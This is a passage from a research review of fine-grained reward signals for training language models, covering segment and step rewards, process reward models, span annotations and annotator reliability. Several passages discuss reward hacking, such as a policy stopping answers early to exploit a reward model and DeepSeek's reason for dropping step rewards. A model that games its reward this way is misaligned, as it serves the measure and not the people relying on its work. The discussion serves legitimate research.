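Yin and colleagues trained several versions of Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured how often a judge model preferred each version's answers to those of a fixed reference model on 805 instructions. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this.

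| Reward model | Rewards given | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | Once, at the end | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | Per sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 |
| Token | Per token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 |
| Segment | Per segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 |
| Segment | Once, at the end | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 |
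| Whole response | Per segment | 14.39% | 6.46% | 691 |

With 805 instructions, chance can move a win rate by a point or two, so the whole-response, sentence and token versions are hard to tell apart. The segment version beat all three by a larger margin. It also scored highest with two other starting models. On a version of Phi3.1-mini trained only to imitate example answers, the length-controlled win rates were 26.19% for segments, 22.48% for tokens and 19.39% for whole responses. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they were 25.11%, 23.84% and 21.20%.

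The row in which the segment reward model gave only one reward, at the end, comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. It did no better than an ordinary whole-response reward model. The advantage appeared when the same model's scores arrived during the response, so it did not come from judging complete responses better. The comparison is less clean than the toxicity experiment because the final reward was an average, while the segment rewards were normalised and summed, so the totals no longer agree up to a constant.

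In the last row, a reward model trained on finished responses had to score unfinished ones. The resulting model was worse than the starting model, and its answers were less than half as long. Such a reward model probably gives incomplete answers low scores, so each further segment would reduce the policy's total reward, and the policy would get more reward by stopping early.

The method is also sensitive to how the rewards are normalised and assigned to tokens. The length-controlled win rate fell to 19.64% without normalisation, and to 17.34% with a single mean and standard deviation for all positions. It was 26.34% when each token received the segment's full reward instead of a share, and 25.98% when the whole reward stayed on the segment's last token. All four are below the 27.05% achieved with one reward at the end. Denser rewards helped only in the full recipe, and each extra choice in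 a recipe is a chance to fit it to the benchmark. That worry is smaller because the method also won on two other models, and because one of the rejected choices did better on another benchmark. With the reward on the last token, the policy won 39.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, against 34.0% for the full recipe. However, its answers there were also longer, and that win rate isn't corrected for length.

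### How long should a segment be?

Yin and colleagues also varied the entropy threshold. Thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25, which gave segments averaging between 10 and 22 tokens, all worked much better than 1.5, which gave the shortest segments. This suggests that a broad range of segment lengths works, at least for small chat models.

The case against rewarding single tokens is that many are fragments whose contribution depends on the text that follows, which the reward model doesn't have when it scores them. Yin and colleagues give the Llama 3.1 tokens "Brit", "cod" and "neo" as examples. In an answer about Buddhism, their token-level model gave high rewards to pieces of words such as "meditation". In an answer about earthquakes that kept repeating one sentence, it continued to reward tokens in the repeats, while the segment model gave all the repeats low scores. These are two selected examples,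 and the token version still had a higher length-controlled rate than the whole-response version on all three starting models.

A token-level reward can instead reflect the token's effect on the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes training a reward model so that its output after each token approximates the expected final score, given the text so far. The change in output from one token to the next is then the amount by which that token raised or lowered the expected score. These changes telescope, just as the toxicity rewards do. A fragment that gives no information about the final score should leave the expected score unchanged and receive a reward of zero. Such a model can also replace PPO's separate value model, which saves computing power.

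*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) scores whole sentences, because longer segments make the scores too coarse and shorter ones are hard to assess accurately. GPT-4o scores each sentence, and the method uses these scores to weight the sentences in DPO, which needs no reward model. One version scored only helpfulness, so it added segments without adding criteria. On AlpacaEval, this version raised the length-controlled win rate of a Qwen2 model from 29.07% with ordinary DPO to 31.07%, but that of a Llama 3 model only from 31.68% to 31.78%. Even these small gains may come partly from GPT-4o's extra judgements, which ordinary DPO did not have.

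*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.7% over a whole-response model on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. The sentence-level model calculates a sentence's reward by subtracting its output at the start of the sentence from its output at the end. If it added these rewards with equal weight, the intermediate outputs would cancel and leave a single score for the whole response, so any gain has to come from giving some sentences more weight than others.

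That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results for sentences in Yin and colleagues' table, because their "sentences" also ended at commas, colons and semicolons. This makes them closer to the sub-sentences that Wu and colleagues used for relevance. Pieces of that size are often ten or twenty tokens long, about as long as the segments that did well, so length alone can't explain the difference. The position of the cuts may matter more, or some other part of the training may have hurt the sentence version, since it produced the longest answers.

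*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a fixed total reward among the sentences of a response, trying to keep any important sentence from getting too little. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens according to their relative importance. The paper argues that splitting the share evenly, as Yin and colleagues do, dilutes the signal from the few words that matter. A fixed total also has the advantage that adding sentences doesn't increase the reward.

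The question-answering experiment showed that human marks are unreliable for segments shorter than a clause. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole responses can score shorter segments, but nobody has checked whether it divides the credit among them correctly.

### Step rewards in mathematics

In a worked solution, the natural segment is a step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two using versions of GPT-4 and MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. The training data contained 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

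The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of those steps is at 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.06, so high probabilities on the other steps can't make up for a low one.

To test the reward models, the researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used each reward model to pick one. The process model's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process model's picks were correct 72.9% of the time, the outcome model's 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

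The two large models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test with small ones. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, changing only the labels, and used the large process model in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better than models trained on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large process model also worked better than labels based on a check of the final answer, because that check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

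An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that step feedback and outcome feedback gave similar accuracy on easier, grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, since in their own results a small amount of step feedback also performed about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback. They explain the advantage of step labels in terms of credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a label that shows where the mistake is adds much more information than one that only marks the attempt as wrong.

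Here the step labels produced a better reward model, whereas in the toxicity experiment the reward function was fixed and sentence rewards only helped the policy learn from it. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results don't directly show how well a policy would train on step rewards. Choosing among a hundred solutions can exploit only the reward model's errors on those hundred, but reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy, throughout training, towards whatever scores well.

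### Why DeepSeek gave them up, and where they stand now

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its reasoning model, and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping it up to date requires a retraining pipeline. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used only fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format.

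Reward hacking is also a concern without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same problem with a learned reward model for helpfulness, where exploiting the reward model's errors could make the policy worse at complex reasoning. Step rewards do create more opportunities for this, since the reward model judges every step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that R1 would not have learned to notice its mistakes and backtrack if rewards had scored every step. That seems plausible for a penalty on each wrong step, because a policy that avoids all risky steps has little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes. The argument is less convincing against rewards that measure progress, which could add back for the correction what they subtracted for the mistake. The guide limits its argument to tasks where a program can check the answer, and acknowledges that an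 outcome reward may not be enough for tasks like creative writing.

Step rewards remained in use after R1. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes process reward models as a key component in training and in choosing among answers, though still expensive. Human labels on steps are hard to collect in quantity. Instead, researchers usually have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count the successes. This takes a lot of computing and can misjudge the step, for instance when later attempts recover from an error. Fan and colleagues train a model to write out a check of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution, and they reward only the verdict. Careful checking makes correct verdicts more likely, so the model can learn to check steps without step labels. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a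 4-billion-parameter model did well on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in reasoning.

Other recent work keeps the outcome reward primary. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the finding that process models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. It therefore centres the step scores separately for correct and incorrect solutions before adding them to the outcome reward, so that fluency doesn't give a wrong solution an advantage over a correct one. The step scores still matter most when all the solutions in a GRPO group succeed or all fail, since the outcome reward then gives no signal. *FaithMed* (2026) uses step rewards to assess whether a medical model's reasoning is faithful to the evidence it has found, which the final answer can't show. It compares each step with other steps taken on similar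 evidence.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer favours guessing an answer and then checking it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. The paper proposes penalising the process in training, but nobody has yet run the controlled experiment needed to test this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems fair in saying that step rewards are denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect, and easier to hack if they specify the wrong thing.

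### Is a final score harder to learn from in principle?

A final score seems to contain much less information than a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the difference is smaller than it looks. They consider a process of $H$ steps in which each step has a true reward, and a dataset that reveals only the total for each attempt. A learner fits step rewards $\hat r$ so that their sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

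$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected total under the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of attempts in the data, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered, which must include the true one. The sign $\lesssim$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. A similar bound holds for preference comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

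The coverage condition $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often $\pi$ meets them and how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, did. For example, the data might come from twenty successive random choices between left and right, while the new policy always goes left. If a situation is just the number of choices made so far, the ratio is 2 at every step, but the ratio for the complete route is $2^{20}$, over a million. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from totals depended on the ratio for complete routes.

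The difficulty is that errors can cancel. A fitted reward might be too high on one step and too low on the next, and still give the right total. Jia and colleagues observe that when many routes lead into a situation and many lead out of it, the errors before and after it can't vary much independently, because the totals would then be wrong for some combination of routes. The errors therefore stay limited on new combinations too. The theorem guarantees accurate totals for a policy, but the reward on an individual step can still be wrong.

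Language models fit the condition badly because a model's situation is all the text written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues point out that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then essentially becomes the ratio for the complete text. Step-by-step feedback depends on the same coverage in the worst case, so the two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but the bound may require an impractical amount of data for both.

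This is consistent with the faster training in the toxicity experiment. The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to estimate unknown rewards, when the data already exist and the learner can find the best policy for its estimates. In the toxicity experiment, Perspective supplied the rewards, so they were known, and the difficulty was using PPO to optimize the policy for them. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms.

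Lightman and colleagues' reward models did have to learn from data, so the theorem fits their case more closely. But two methods count as equal under the theorem even if the amounts of data they need differ by a factor such as $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. By the bound, doubling the number of steps at the same coverage can multiply the data needed by eight, which matters to a laboratory that pays for labels. The theorem also assumes that the total reward reflects every step, which is false when only the final answer is checked and bad reasoning reaches a correct one.

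Jia and colleagues have a second result about building step rewards from outcomes. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of eventual success after each step by having a model finish the solution many times. Two solutions each start with a 0.5 chance of success.

| | Chance after each of three steps | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution that fails | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
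| Solution that succeeds | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Rewarding each segment by the chance of success after it favours the failure, because a promising position that comes to nothing is rewarded repeatedly. Rewarding the change in that chance gives a total that depends only on the start and the end. In reinforcement learning, the chance after a step is a Q-value and the change is an advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantages of any policy preserves the optimal policy, and that rewarding Q-values can produce a policy that is far from optimal. The rewards in the toxicity experiment were changes of this kind. If the whole-response reward model in Yin and colleagues' worst result rewarded each segment with the score of the text so far, instead of the change in that score, that may be one more reason why it failed.

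## How well can people mark what is wrong, and at what cost?

Wu and colleagues had workers mark errors under strict definitions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead marked whatever they liked or disliked in answers to open-ended requests. Marking took little longer than choosing the better of two answers.

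GPT-4.1 wrote the requests based on customer reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. One request, based on a customer's review, was for a staff training programme for fast-food restaurants. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote two answers to each request, with the source document in its prompt. In a pilot, three annotators explained their marks in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as wordiness or misrepresenting the source. Four new annotators then highlighted passages, ticked reasons and chose the better answer overall.

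The dataset has 277 marked responses, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. The passages average about 80 words, so a typical mark covers several sentences.

Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two responses, and 419 seconds just to compare them. They highlighted about ten passages and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which is too much work for 36 extra seconds, so the marking probably replaced some of the deliberation that a comparison requires anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly explain that annotators have to read both long answers closely and think about their reasons even if they never write them down. In QA-FEEDBACK, marking took no longer than comparing. Marking might add proportionally more time with short answers, which are quick to read.

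### From marks to preference pairs

The researchers used the marks to build preference pairs instead of training a reward model on them. They gave Llama its own response, the source document, and one annotator's marks and reasons, and told it to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. A response with three disliked passages therefore produces four versions, including the original, and each version is treated as better than the one before it. Neighbouring versions form the preference pairs, which are used for DPO or one of its variants.

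CH-Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of making pairs from the same annotation work. Elo ratings summarise how often each model's answers won.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two sampled responses, compared by annotators | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
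| Original and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighbouring versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The gap of 169 points between the last row and ordinary comparisons means human judges would prefer the last model's answer about 73% of the time. But people judged only 263 pairs of answers, spread over seven models and 40 requests, so this estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, or a 51% to 81% win rate. The model judge, which made 2,898 comparisons, put the gap higher, at 207 to 291 points.

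### What produced the gain?

The experiment introduced rewrites as well as a different form of feedback. Ordinary comparisons can only teach a model to prefer one of two answers it already writes, while a rewrite may be better than both. So the gain may come mostly from the rewriting rather than the marks. Testing this would require training on rewrites that Llama made with no marks, or with only a general comment on the whole answer, and the researchers report no such test.

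In the table, a model that only imitated the finished rewrites did no better than the starting model, so training on better text was not enough to improve it. The policy seems to have needed the contrast between a faulty version and its correction.

The models also started from different points, because every model trained on rewritten pairs had first learned to imitate the full rewrites, unlike the model trained on ordinary comparisons. This probably explains little of the gap, since imitation barely changed the ratings, although two models with equal ratings can still respond differently to further training. The researchers also used validation data to choose the training loss for each method. They chose DPO for the ordinary comparisons and a variant designed for very similar pairs for everything else. That seems fair, because training on neighbouring versions with plain DPO sometimes made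 the model degenerate badly.

The number of pairs doesn't explain the gain either, since 277 neighbouring pairs did about as well as all 1,303. The step-by-step procedure didn't clearly help. Neighbouring versions beat full rewrites by 22 points, but the interval easily includes zero, and a model can write a full rewrite in one pass. Fixing only the first disliked passage worked less well, at least according to the model judge. The pairs made this way mostly concern the early part of an answer, so a model may learn little from them about the rest.

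The small dataset also favours rewrites. A comparison contributes very little information, and developers normally collect many thousands of them. With only 277 pairs, a method that extracts more from each annotated response has an advantage, which could shrink with more data. CH-Wang and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and say they don't know whether the method would improve frontier models. A stronger model would have fewer obvious faults to fix but would be better at fixing them.

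### A cleaner test in translation

Machine translation offers a better test of whether the location of an error matters, because researchers have collected marked errors in translations for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its category and severity. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) trained models directly on these marks, without a reward model. The training data consisted of about 59,000 English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations that competing systems had submitted to the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The trained models had only 602 million parameters.

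For each marked stretch, the method adds the loss

$$-|w| \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole stretch, and $w$ is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Zhang and colleagues discuss a translation that says "disguise" where it should say "adversity". Suppose the model splits the wrong word into "dis", with a probability of 0.5, and "guise", with a probability of 0.9 after "dis". The whole word has a probability of 0.45, and if the error is minor the loss is 0.60. Lowering the probability of "dis" to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.09, with no need to teach the model that "guise" is a bad continuation of "dis".

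The method treats text before the first error as an example to imitate. It ignores unmarked text after that error because the text continues a translation that the model should not have started.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with the same kind of loss that penalised the whole translation if it contained any error. Both versions used the same translations, including human reference translations, so they differed mainly in whether they used error locations. On MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better, the version with locations scored 2.88 for German and the version without them scored 3.16. For Chinese to English, the scores were almost equal, at 3.97 and 3.99. DPO on pairs ranked by the same error marks scored 3.56 for German and 4.06 for Chinese to English.

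So location helped clearly in one language pair and hardly at all in the other. Much of the German gain came from simply ignoring everything after the first error. In a series of runs without reference translations, penalising the marked stretches improved the score from 3.49 to 3.33 (lower is better), and ignoring the text after the first error improved it to 2.94. No people judged the results, and MetricX had been trained on marks on translations from the same competitions. COMET, a second measure that had not been trained on them, also showed that locations helped in German.

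### Feedback from users' replies

People often complain about a system's work as they use it, which gives developers feedback without any annotation time. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used such complaints to train a coding agent. The data came from the company's senior engineers, who had used a coding assistant for everyday tasks. Nobody marked any text, and a language model read each reply and labelled the user's attitude to the assistant's previous turn as positive, neutral or negative. After the opening requests, about 77% of replies were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually moved on to the next task.

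Each segment is the agent's whole response to one request, which may include many commands and edits. The feedback therefore locates a problem within a long conversation, but not within a turn. For a segment $S$, let $r_S$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it, and let $z$ be a running average of these values. The loss is

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w \, \sigma\big(\beta (r_S - z)\big) & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -\lambda_l \, \sigma\big(-\beta (r_S - z)\big) & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

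Span-KTO trains the model to make segments that users approved of more likely than under the reference model, and segments they disapproved of less likely. The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much approved and disapproved segments count. Neutral segments serve as ordinary examples to imitate. Span-KTO adapts an earlier method that learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need pairs.

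Span-KTO raised the share of solved tasks on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, from 14.8% when the model was trained to imitate everything. The share also rose by 7.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to real software, and results improved on the other three benchmarks. The team also tried a simpler method that still imitated every segment but gave negative ones less weight. A weight of 0.8 helped somewhat, but leaving out negative segments lowered the average on three SWE-bench tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, perhaps because a turn that annoyed the user may still consist mostly of sound work.

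The team chose $\beta$ using three of the benchmarks it later reported, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. With the worst of the three $\beta$ values, the average was still 43.8%, above plain imitation but slightly below the best result from reweighting.

These results don't show that it matters which turn the user complained about. Span-KTO differs from imitation both in using a label for each turn and in pushing the policy away from bad examples. Applying the same loss to whole conversations would separate the two effects, but the team reports no such test. Its check of the labels is also weak, because the language model that labeled the replies also decided which conversations had failed. Negative replies appeared much more often in failed conversations than in successful ones (61% against 8%).

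### Why do annotators mark different things?

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their annotators work on the same 100 items. The annotators' agreement on which answer was better had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on which exact passages to mark and why was negligible. Wu and colleagues' workers seldom marked the same words either, but they agreed well on which sentences and clauses contained errors.

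CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as noise, because nobody told the annotators to list every fault, and one annotator might leave out many marks that she would accept if she saw them. This explanation is plausible, and an example shows how much disagreement it could account for. Suppose a text has ten errors, and two careful annotators each find five of them, independently and with no false alarms. On average they share 2.5 errors, so F1, the usual measure of overlap, averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no marks in common) to 1 (identical marks).

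Professional translators reach about that level. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) calculated an F1 of 0.51 between translators who had marked the same WMT texts from 2023, counting two marks as a match if they overlapped by at least one character. When severity also had to match, agreement was higher on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33). Agreement on spelling was only 0.14, even though people's values hardly differ there. This is probably partly because one translator missed errors that the other marked, though disagreement over an error's category also lowers the figure.

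*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. Translators revised an existing set of error marks, which came from themselves, another translator or an automatic system. They changed their own marks least, other people's more, and the automatic ones most. A main benefit of the second pass seems to have been finding errors that the first had missed. So missed errors matter a good deal, but translators also disagree with some of each other's marks.

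Some marks are wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test and then marked errors in short texts that language models had written from data, such as weather forecasts. The researchers checked 108 of the workers' marks and judged 49 correct, 17 correct except for the category, 31 incorrect, and the rest partly correct or undecidable.

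Nobody has run such checks on open-ended requests, where differences in values probably matter more. One annotator may want more detail in a passage that another finds too wordy, and CH-Wang and colleagues' checklist includes both complaints. Their annotators also agreed only moderately on comparisons. Everyone gave exactly one answer to each comparison, so unlisted faults can't be the direct cause of the disagreement. The annotators must have overlooked different faults, weighed them differently or judged carelessly.

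The right way to train depends on whether annotators more often mark things wrongly or miss errors. If many marks are mistakes, a developer should have several people mark each text and keep only the marks that two or more share. If annotators mostly miss things, that policy would discard real errors that only one person noticed, so the developer should instead combine everyone's marks and treat unmarked text as unchecked. Wu and colleagues' classifiers learned to treat unmarked clauses as free of errors, and Zhang and colleagues' method imitates unmarked text before the first error, so both can reinforce faults that nobody marked. Rewritten pairs are less prone to this because most unmarked text appears in both versions, so a model learns little from the pair about whether that text is good.

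If annotators want different things, keeping every mark penalises whatever anyone dislikes, while keeping only the marks they share ignores what a minority dislikes. CH-Wang and colleagues base each rewrite on one person's marks, which keeps the rewrite consistent, but they then train a single policy on all the pairs. If one annotator's pairs add detail and another's remove it, the policy gets conflicting training signals, much as it would from contradictory comparisons. To separate such preferences, a developer would have to record who made each mark.

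### Can models do the marking?

Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $500 per 1,000 marked texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini marked the same number for $3.60. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, close to the crowdworkers' 45.3%, though the models' figure includes a second, harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. Even the models' correct marks overlapped with the human marks by only 24%, or 51% without requiring the categories to match. Low agreement with human annotators therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's marks are bad, because the model may have found real errors.

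Professional translators are harder to match. Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with them, on translations from two years of WMT.

| F1 with a human annotator | Another person | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 2023, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| 2023, major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| 2025, any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 2025, overlap by character | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

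The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None was among the strongest available by October 2026, and all but Gemini ran with reasoning off or low. Better models might therefore narrow the gap. The 2023 texts may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the models' results in the first three rows.

Models mark minor errors least reliably, and this matters for training because a policy's serious errors become rarer as it improves, leaving mostly minor ones. Models can also consistently miss a serious fault. In the 2025 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human annotators and the models had the same instructions, to score a translation in the wrong variety as zero. The humans did so, but the models gave these translations high scores. Training on the models' scores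 would therefore do little to teach a policy to write Egyptian Arabic.

CH-Wang and colleagues have not tried their method with marks made by a model instead of people. The model would then criticise its own answers, rewrite them and learn from the result. They suggest keeping some human feedback, at least to check that the outcome still matches what people value. The Qwen team had its labelling model detect when a user is dissatisfied, which takes much less skill than finding the error without the user's reaction.

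People and models can also share the work. Almaghout and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan in which annotators who started from a model's marks recorded 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without those marks. Skipping segments where the model had marked no errors cut the budget by 24%. The extra marks could be errors that people would otherwise have missed, or model suggestions that they accepted too readily. The saving also depends on the model correctly identifying error-free segments, because nobody checks the skipped ones. In Almaghout and colleagues' 2025 data, models were worse at this than people.

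## Do overall preferences hide criteria that people care about?

The complaint that a single preference score hides criteria such as factuality can mean three things. People may give factuality too little weight when they judge a whole response. A reward model trained on their judgements may then give it too little weight as well. Or the reward model may be unable to distinguish true responses from false ones at all, so adjusting its output could not help.

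These problems need different remedies. If annotators overlook the mistake in the response that credited Pope Gregory XIII with inventing the leap year, the labels are wrong, and the developer needs more careful annotators. If annotators notice the mistake but the reward model still learns to favour confident statements, the developer needs comparisons that separate confidence from truth. If the reward model can detect the mistake but its score mostly reflects tone, a few extra labels might be enough to get a factuality score from the same model.

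### What do overall scores reflect?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well overall scores reflect specific errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people and by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
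- acting outside a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then used a lasso regression to predict the scores from the errors. The regression gives each error type a weight that estimates how far the score falls when the error is present, and it sets small weights to zero. Six of the ten types had a weight above zero. Refusal had by far the most influence, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less.

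The zero weights don't show that people tolerate harmful content or bad grammar, because these errors were very rare. If the researchers applied the usual lasso formula to the raw yes-or-no marks, it reduces the weight of an error with frequency $p$ by roughly $0.01/(p(1-p))$. Crowdworkers marked about one text in 300 as harmful, so the reduction is about three points on a scale where the worst and best ratings are only four points apart. For factual errors, which they marked in about 6% of texts, it is less than 0.2 points. So the method can hide an effect of harmful content, but it doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors.

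### Do people not care, or not notice?

A low weight for factuality could mean that people don't care much about it. A wrong detail in a product description may bother them less than a refusal, which leaves them with nothing. Or they may care about factuality but miss the errors. Developers should correct only for the missed errors. If someone knows a date is wrong and still prefers the response, a reward model that gives the date little weight represents that person's preference correctly.

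Hosking and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people miss many errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more cautiously or more assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
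|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In texts generated without an instruction about style, crowdworkers found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and in assertive texts less than a tenth as often. This was despite instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The people who gave only overall scores had no such instructions, so they probably noticed even fewer errors.

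The researchers' figures come from at most about 60 texts per style, so the differences between styles in their column could be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis. But the gap between 4.3% and 20.3% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and these followed the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors primes people to take them into account, which would fit the idea that people care about errors once they look for them. However, the same people gave both the error marks and these scores, so the two would agree more even without priming.

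A more direct test would show people the errors they had missed and ask whether they wanted to change their scores. Hosking and colleagues didn't run this test, so it's unclear how much of the low weight comes from inattention. The language models they studied are also out of date. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot.

### Why separate ratings don't fully solve this

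Even when annotators rate factuality separately, their overall impression of a response can influence that rating. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such a response deserves a low relevance rating, but the mismatch doesn't make it any less true. The instructions told annotators to judge factuality regardless of the request.

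Annotators correctly marked the mismatched responses down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request, but also marked them down for factuality and self-contradiction, which the mismatch can't affect. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse. This suggests that a bad impression lowers marks mainly on criteria that take effort to check. Annotators agreed least about factuality (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusal (0.94). Some may also have misread the question, since a correct summary of the wrong article looks false to someone comparing it with the right article.

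Assertive wording is a particular problem because it hides errors and also goes with high overall scores. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complex language. These correlations don't show causation, since good answers may sound more assertive. The instruction to write assertively did raise quality scores slightly, and the instruction to write cautiously gave the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so tone wasn't the only thing that changed.

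If people reward assertiveness, RLHF should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

### Finding the criteria in preference data

Hosking and colleagues chose their criteria in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding criteria in preference comparisons that have no criterion labels, and applies it to seven public datasets.

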